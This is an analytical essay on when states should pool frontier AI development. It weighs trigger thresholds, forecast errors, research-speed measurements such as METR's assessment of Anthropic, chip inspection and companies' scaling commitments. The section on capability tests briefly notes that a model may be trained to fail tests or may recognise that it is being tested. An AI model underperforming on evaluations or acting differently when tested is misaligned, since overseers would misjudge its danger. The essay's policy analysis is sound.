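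The leading country also has to consider its rivals. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the leader is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A merger that halted its members' work for longer than that could give the lead to a country outside the merger.

Lead time can matter more than accuracy. Suppose one alarm responds to an early sign, detects 80 percent of real dangers and leaves enough time to act on 90 percent of those. Another responds to a late sign, detects 95 percent and leaves enough time to act on 10 percent of those. The first gives useful warning of 72 percent of real dangers, and the second of 9.5 percent.

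A short lead time also raises the cut-off. If pooling has a chance s of finishing in time, it prevents an average loss of s × C_late, so the cut-off becomes C_early / (C_early + s × C_late). For the party that thinks acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early, an even chance of finishing in time raises the cut-off from 10 percent to 18 percent. A one-in-four chance raises it to 31 percent, and the single alarm at 25 percent no longer justifies pooling. States that set the trigger too late may therefore have a good reason not to pool when it goes off.

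States can shorten D by drafting the treaty, choosing the judges and building secure data centres before the alarm. They can lengthen T by slowing development. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study caps on how fast developers may scale up a technology, which adjust as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately knows. But developers might race to get ahead of a trigger they can see coming, which would shorten T.

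### When waiting for evidence pays

Waiting for more evidence after an alarm can be sensible. Suppose the party that considers pooling too late nine times as bad as pooling needlessly has heard one alarm and can get a second, independent test in three months. Three in four alarms are false, so if it pools now, its expected loss is 0.75 times the loss from a needless merger. If it waits and follows the second test, its expected loss from mistakes is 0.48 on the same scale, so the new information is worth 0.27.

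That holds only if pooling can still work three months later. If it can't, and the danger is real, the party suffers the full loss from acting too late. With these figures, waiting is better only if the chance that a three-month delay would make pooling too late is below about 15 percent.

Climate economists face a similar choice between acting early and waiting to learn more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a model in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. With AI, both the learning and the change may be fast, so this result gives little guidance on whether to wait. States would have to compare the time until the next good test with the time they have left to act.

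What people do while they wait also matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, which means scaling a technology up and watching the effects, from learning by waiting, which means holding it at its present scale while researchers study it. Developers who ask governments to wait for evidence usually intend to keep scaling. If nobody can reverse that scaling, only holding the technology at its present scale preserves the option of stopping. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise conclude that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns. They find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption.

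Pooling can combine both kinds of learning, because the joint project can still train new models while it controls the pace. But the project may be hard to dissolve once it holds most of the world's computing power. The risk of irreversible harm is a good argument for pooling early only if states could dissolve the project more easily than they could undo the harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, which he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot predict its social effects. By the time they see the effects, the economy depends on the technology and changing it is hard. Collingridge had little confidence in better prediction and wanted societies to keep their technologies correctable.

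Experience since then has been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and then cleaned them up. They could do this because the ways exhaust causes harm were familiar. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection.

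Frontier AI has some of the second advantage, since a few companies train it in a few very large data centres. But it is one of the hard cases on knowledge, because the ways it causes harm are new, its capabilities are vague and widely spread, and much depends on how people react. Catching up late also works only if the damage is gradual and reversible. Collingridge's own remedy fails too when damage is irreversible, because nobody can correct an AI system that has escaped human control or recall published weights.

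Pooling would be technically easiest before many actors can build dangerous systems, but it would be politically hardest then because few governments yet believe in the danger. As evidence accumulates, governments become more willing to act but less able to control the technology. A trigger could help by letting them commit to a response while they still have that control and carry it out once they have the evidence.

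The trigger would have to be worded precisely. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites research on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure leads governments to be optimistic when safe catch levels are uncertain, and so to allow too much fishing. Governments that gain money and power from AI would have the same motive to explain away an ambiguous alarm.

### Whether 2023 was too early

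In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are an excellent source of insight, and that another year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the letter seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling.

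The absence of a disaster over three years is weak evidence, because a risk of a few percent a year would usually produce no disaster in that time. Amodei's point about research is stronger, but it doesn't account for how long institutions take to build. An agency proposed in the month of the open letter, and set up as quickly as the IAEA, would have been established in October 2026. By then Amodei was calling for global coordination. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of development. Governments could have begun that work in 2023 without stopping any training runs. Preparation therefore needs a much earlier trigger than pooling, and its threshold can be lower because a false alarm would waste only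 some diplomacy and planning.

How much earlier depends on forecasts, and recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
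| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

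Todd had expected more progress than most people. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed described in *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario from the AI Futures Project. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

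One-year forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. States could rely more on forecasts if they could pool development within a year. If pooling takes two or three years, they should set the trigger earlier than the median forecast suggests. These were also forecasts of capability, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting when a capability becomes dangerous.

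## Measures of capability, computing power and research speed

A measurement is a good indicator of when to pool if it rises with the danger, reaches its threshold while states still have time to act, can be checked by a rival state, and is hard for anyone with an interest in the result to manipulate. Rivals need to be able to check it because neither the United States nor China would give up its own projects on the other's word. Every measure researchers use today fails at least one of these conditions. The speed of AI research is among the measures closest to the danger, but it is the hardest for a rival to see.

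### Computing power

Computing power is the most visible measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computers in Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, used 946 megawatts. Nobody can hide a site that size from satellites or the electricity grid. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

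The capability a developer gets from this computing depends on its algorithms. If better algorithms again cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a developer whose stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year gains as much as if the stock had grown 7.5-fold with the old algorithms. A treaty limit stated in FLOP would also have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep restricting the same capability, and it would soon cover universities and mid-sized firms.

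A state that watched only the size of training runs might also have missed one of the most important changes of 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Computing power for experiments and for running AI agents may matter more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, and the same chips can serve customers one hour and do research the next.

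Measuring computing power gives long warning, since a large data centre takes many months to build. It shows which organisations could build a dangerous system, but gives little indication of when one of them will.

### Capability tests and task length

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the danger more directly. Evaluators might ask a model to break into a simulated network or solve problems that arise in making a pathogen, then compare its results with those of human experts. Passing is strong evidence that a model has the capability, because it is unlikely to get through a long series of hard tasks by luck. Failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the evaluators may have given the model poor tools, the developer may have trained it to fail, or the model may have recognised the test. A developer that wants to avoid a trigger therefore has more ways to lower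 a score than a government that wants to set one off has to raise it.

Tests also go out of date. When a model scores 94 percent on FrontierMath, a better model can score only slightly higher, and harder tests are expensive. If two specialists each attempt 50 new tasks that take 32 hours apiece, the test's makers must pay for 3,200 hours of work before they test any models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

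METR's best-known measure has no fixed ceiling because it expresses difficulty in time. Testers record how long people need for each task, and METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length had been doubling every four months. States could easily follow this measure because anyone with access to a released model can test the model themselves.

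They would still have to agree on a threshold, and nobody knows which task length matters. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours and a year is about 2,000. If the length of task AI can do doubled every four months, it would take 14 months to grow from a month to a year, so two reasonable thresholds could set off the trigger more than a year apart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds that perhaps no finite length corresponds to the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

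The task-length measure also favours work that a computer can check. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures from about 2024, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

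### The gap between leading countries

Researchers measure a gap in months by taking the lagging country's best score and finding when the leader first reached it. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. A close race and a secure lead are both dangerous, so states would have to decide which they fear more before they could use the gap as a trigger.

The gap in months is also an unstable measure. If the leader's progress has doubled in speed, a six-month gap contains as much progress as a year's gap did before. Theft could close the gap almost overnight. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies soon train an AI able to replace human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Governments can also easily distort the measured gap by asking their companies to hold back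 their best models.

### Research speed

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. It is a natural indicator because the faster AI improves AI, the less time states have to respond to any other danger. But "research speed" can refer to the share of research tasks that AI performs, how much it speeds up researchers, or how much faster the resulting models improve, and these measures can differ by a factor of ten.

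The share of research tasks that AI performs is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to misread. If AI does half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher finishes at most twice as fast. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work. A company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code while its research moves only a little faster, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

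Asking researchers how much faster they work is not reliable either. Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in an earlier risk report, and METR (2026) replied that the results gave little information about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys badly. Randomised trials used to be a better method, but METR (2026) has found that they too are becoming unreliable, because they depend on finding developers willing to do some of their work without AI.

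#### How METR measured it

METR therefore looked mainly at results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the procedure. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

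METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and called that judgment substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues convert METR's findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is roughly what one gets by adding 80 percent of the increase to the old rate.

| What the figure describes | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of Anthropic's models since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times | METR |
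| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | METR |
| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI alone | 1.7 times | Lifland and colleagues |
| Speed-up of researchers' labour needed to double overall progress | About 10 times | Cotra |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR |
| The same, after allowing for more research computing | Under 50% | Tadepalli |

#### Why the estimates differ

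The figure of ten comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three.

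Labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures agree surprisingly well, though each is weak evidence by itself.

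Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent leaves AI with about 44 percent, which is consistent with his conclusion that AI's share is below half.

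The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made computing power more useful, AI was still a cause of the whole increase. But the distinction matters a lot for policy, because if Tadepalli is right, governments could slow recursive self-improvement by limiting the computing power companies use for research. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure how much an AI helps its users.

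METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes, and falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. The baseline is another source of disagreement, because an unusually slow earlier period would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis.

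#### Research speed as a trigger

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In a public report in August, the company said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Governments would have had the same argument over a treaty threshold of 2.

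Much of that argument would be about the standard of proof. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2. A treaty that required 95 percent confidence that the speed had more than doubled would be much further from its threshold, since the interval goes down to 1.5. But a treaty that took effect as soon as nobody could confidently rule out a doubling would already be in force. The treaty would have to fix the index, the baseline period, the models to include and the level of confidence in advance, and include a procedure for adding new tests, because the old ones reach their ceilings.

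The lead time is short. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use several methods to forecast when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. Their medians and extrapolations run from February 2027 to mid-2028, or about three to twenty months after METR's assessment. Even in their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than four percent. If pooling took 18 months, a trigger set at a doubling would come too late under most of these forecasts.

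States could set the threshold lower. When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues assumed that the speed-up due to AI was 1.2 in May 2026, they found that a trigger at that level would have given six months' more warning. However, 1.2 is close to the bottom of the range that METR got just by varying its analysis, so nobody could have shown convincingly that the threshold had been reached. Evidence this weak might justify drafting a treaty or appointing inspectors, but it would hardly justify a merger.

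Outside checks also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was published in November, almost four months after that date.

### Speed limits on AI that improves AI

Two American proposals would regulate research speed directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation include speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He wants to slow AI development enough to manage the risks, but thinks stopping it is infeasible and undesirable. Developers would have to wait between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to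 require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A waiting period has a modest effect while people still do most of the work. If a company needs six months to develop each new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8 percent and a 90-day wait by about 50 percent. If automation cut the work to one month, a 90-day wait would make the cycle four times as long. The limit therefore becomes stricter as the danger grows, without anyone having to measure the danger. However short the work becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most four cycles a year, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. Neither wait limits how much each new model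 improves on the last.

Enforcement would require the date the company finished the model and a record of how its staff used it afterwards. Those are simpler facts than a speed-up of 1.9, but companies could still dispute them. A developer might update one model continuously and never declare a new one, or describe work that improves the next model as testing. Staff could also keep using the previous model for research during the wait.

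The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such limits address the outcome more directly than a waiting period does, but they need an agreed index of capability. A limit stated in index points would also reward developers for scoring badly, and developers control much of the testing. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, at the end of the range of dates in the November forecasts.

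Neither proposal would pool AI development, and both would bind only companies under American law. They could still help test the premise that competition is to blame. If the United States and China each adopted a speed limit and then relaxed it because the other was catching up, governments would have good reason to believe that national rules could not contain the race. A treaty might name such a relaxation as a separate indicator, since everyone can easily see a change in a published law.

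### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Does it track the danger? | Lead time | Can a rival observe it? | Can developers or governments game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Loosely, and less as algorithms improve | Long but vague | Yes, mostly from outside | To some extent, by splitting training runs or moving chips to research |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Closely when a model passes, poorly when it fails | Short, because a pass means the capability already exists | Only with access to the model | Yes, by lowering scores |
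| Task length | Partly, with a bias toward work that computers can check | Possibly long, but with no agreed threshold | Yes, for released models | Yes, by holding back the best models |
| Research speed | Closely | About 3 to 20 months from a doubling, on the November forecasts | Barely, without internal data | Yes, through the choice of baseline, models and tests |
| Gap between countries | Ambiguously, because large and small gaps are both dangerous | Short, because theft can close it | Only for released models | Yes, by hiding progress |

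Rivals can see only measures that track the danger poorly, because those that track it well depend on records inside companies. States would have to improve access to that evidence, since no choice of threshold can solve the problem.

### How rivals could share the evidence

#### Chip tracking and inspection

Governments could start by tracking chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a Chip Security bill among the measures Amodei wants Congress to pass. One way to track a chip is for a trusted server to send it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and to time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. This method shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is being used for.

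To detect a training run that exceeds a computing limit, inspectors would have to visit data centres and account for the chips' time. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would need 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, so inspectors who came every three months would see any such run before it finished. They could compare the site's records with its electricity use and repeat a random sample of the declared calculations to check that the results match.

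Research is harder to distinguish from ordinary business, because an agent writing code for a customer and one writing code for the next model put similar loads on the chips. Inspectors would need internal records of who ran each job and why, which even a cooperative company may hesitate to provide. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

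#### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in September, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

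Access of this kind produced the best public evidence on research speed, but the public saw little of it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because more convincing evidence about research speed may also be more useful to a competitor. It would be more serious between countries, since an evaluator who learned how an American company trains its models so efficiently could save a Chinese company months of work.

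States could try to share the finding without sharing the evidence behind it. Evaluators from both countries would examine the data in a secure room and release only an agreed answer, such as whether the speed-up exceeded the threshold. METR's experience offers some support for this, since it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, although readers had to trust its judgment. A government would be more likely to trust the answer if its own experts had been in the room, but those experts would remember what they had learned. Evaluators from countries without a frontier developer would be less of a risk, but the rivals might trust them less.

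Evaluators' independence would need protection. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Under a treaty, evaluators should have a right of access for a fixed term and be banned from taking jobs at the companies they inspect.

#### Joint expert panels

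Somebody would still have to interpret the evidence, and a recent case in cryptography shows how quickly experts can do this. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same month, so it either saw the papers in advance or finished within a day. It found that the attack did not break the American encryption standards, expected the attack to improve, and advised continuing the move to quantum-resistant codes.

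The cryptographers had two advantages that a panel on research speed would lack. A computer could check Anthropic's proofs, so they did not have to trust the company. They also had a precise question to answer, which was whether an attack broke a named standard. METR, by contrast, reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine them. A joint American and Chinese panel would probably have to publish its members' probability estimates and their reasons for disagreeing.

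Such a panel could build on a planned hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set it up. The two governments could also use the hotline to send the panel their first data, perhaps on computing power and released models, and add more sensitive measurements once the panel had shown that it could keep secrets.

### What unreleased models hide

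Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. This affects every indicator. Satellites can show that a company has a large data centre but not what it has trained there. Outside testers measure the capabilities of older models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to the internal models, according to Lorica.

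The delay also distorts comparisons between countries. Suppose American companies use their best models privately for four months while Chinese companies release theirs immediately. If the released models are five months apart, the real gap is nine months. China would underestimate how far behind it was, and a trigger based on a large gap would go off four months late. If Chinese companies were the ones delaying release, the United States could believe it had a lead when it had almost none.

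A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring developers to register a model and give evaluators access as soon as they begin using it internally. Evaluators could run the tests during Amodei's waiting period, when the company could not yet use the model to build its successor. Fourteen days would be very short for that. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit within the longest wait he proposes for the law. Registration would still depend on honest declarations, so inspectors would have to account for enough of each company's computing to notice if it had trained an undeclared model.

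## Commitments tied to capability thresholds

Some AI companies have already made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if one of their models reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to produce such frameworks before the next summit, in France. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework during 2025.

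None of these commitments leads to pooling, and no state is party to them. They are still the closest existing precedent for an AI trigger, because developers have had to apply them to real systems.

### How a tripwire works

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the general form of these commitments. If a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire, its developer must have protections Y in place, and a developer that lacks them must delay releasing or even developing the model. Developers choose X and Y in advance so that they don't have to argue about the response when a finished model is ready for release. They can keep building until a model reaches X, which makes the commitment much less burdensome than an immediate pause.

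Karnofsky reserves tripwires for a narrow class of dangers. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, be able to emerge fairly soon, and be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test. He also looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. The protections must also be hard to provide, since developers might as well adopt easy ones at once. He proposes six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion, and one for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research.

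The condition about difficulty applies well to pooling, because a merger of frontier projects would probably take longer to prepare than any protection a company has promised. States would therefore gain even more from planning it in advance.

A tripwire also needs a safety margin, because a developer that detects a capability only when it arrives has no time to build the protections. Anthropic's first policy required tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of the dangerous level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an illustrative example in which effective computing grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would give about ten months' warning, or about five if progress doubled in speed. States that needed 18 months to carry out a merger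 would need a 27-fold margin, or a 729-fold margin at the doubled speed.

Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could predict a model's distance from a threshold that precisely. Anthropic (2026) admits in the policy's version history that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. A factor of 27 would be no easier to measure, so states could not rely on a safety margin to give them lead time.

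### One tripwire from threat to response

Few people have the expertise to make even a basic chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that advised people as well as a human expert would give that expertise to anyone who could use it. A model reaches Karnofsky's tripwire for these weapons if its advice would give someone with a college education, some time and some money, but no relevant experience, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could be catastrophic. He thinks such a weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage, as the COVID-19 pandemic did.

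In the ideal test, such people would try to make the weapon with the model's help, and researchers would compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead have volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread among people. Karnofsky calls the hardest test that is practical to run a limit evaluation. Developers could rely on tests that are easier to run, such as multiple-choice questions, as long as a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit evaluation too. A model that passes the limit evaluation might still be of little use to a real attacker, but no practical test could settle that, so he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

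The developer would respond by reliably preventing users from coaxing the model into helping, and by storing the weights so securely that nobody can steal them. Either measure may require a technical breakthrough, and a developer that could not do both would have to hold the model back. Governments could reduce the same danger by restricting access to key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis. The right level for the tripwire therefore depends on the world's defences as well as the model.

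These protections suit the threat well because each blocks a route from the model to the weapon. Pooling would block neither route, unless competition had been keeping developers from providing the protections.

### What happened when models came close

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That May, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security and filters that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

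The companies applied a low standard of proof. They acted once they could no longer rule out the capability, without waiting for evidence that it was present. This was practical because the response was fairly inexpensive. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, reports that it could introduce the ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost.

The evidence did not become much clearer afterwards. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models.

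Anthropic hoped to use evidence that a model had reached one of its capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It now says this mostly failed, because its own uncertainty weakened the case for collective action and governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. This is one company's account, which it gave while explaining why it was abandoning a burdensome promise. But nobody else has come as close to using a capability threshold to start joint action.

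If a pooling treaty copied the companies' low standard of proof, doubts about biological weapons could have triggered a merger in 2025, over a problem that developers were already managing with filters. If the treaty required proof, the trial that supplied it might finish one or two models too late. This dilemma is another reason to let doubt trigger only limited measures, such as inspections.

The response to a trigger can also be faulty even when the trigger works. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguard filters that it had missed for eleven months. States in a joint project could miss failures too, so they would need to check that every member had handed over its chips and staff.

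### How the promises changed

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in Version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in writing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

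The rewrite strengthened other promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

| Subject | Before 2026 | Version 3.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay only in situations defined partly by what rivals do | Weakened and tied to rivals |
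| Security against the strongest attackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Weakened |
| Existing protections against weapons misuse | In force since May 2025 | Anthropic will maintain or improve them | Kept |
| A rival's better safeguard | No such promise | A significant effort to match it if the cost is similar | Strengthened |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months | Strengthened |
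| Outside review | Some expert input | Full public review in certain cases | Strengthened |

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that meet its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make the same case, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is where the argument for pooling is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not promise to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

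The other leading developers had set similar conditions a year earlier. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it might adopt the measures only if other companies adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

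Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now consider all such commitments worthless. If Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on what rivals did, it could have said so in 2023. But the companies are also behaving as one would expect if each would like everyone to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. A rule that binds all of them might solve that problem, which a promise by one company cannot.

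### A threshold that kept moving

In some of its revisions, Anthropic tried to define its thresholds more precisely. The hardest to define was the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic added in October 2024, split in two in March 2025 and reworded three times in 2026.

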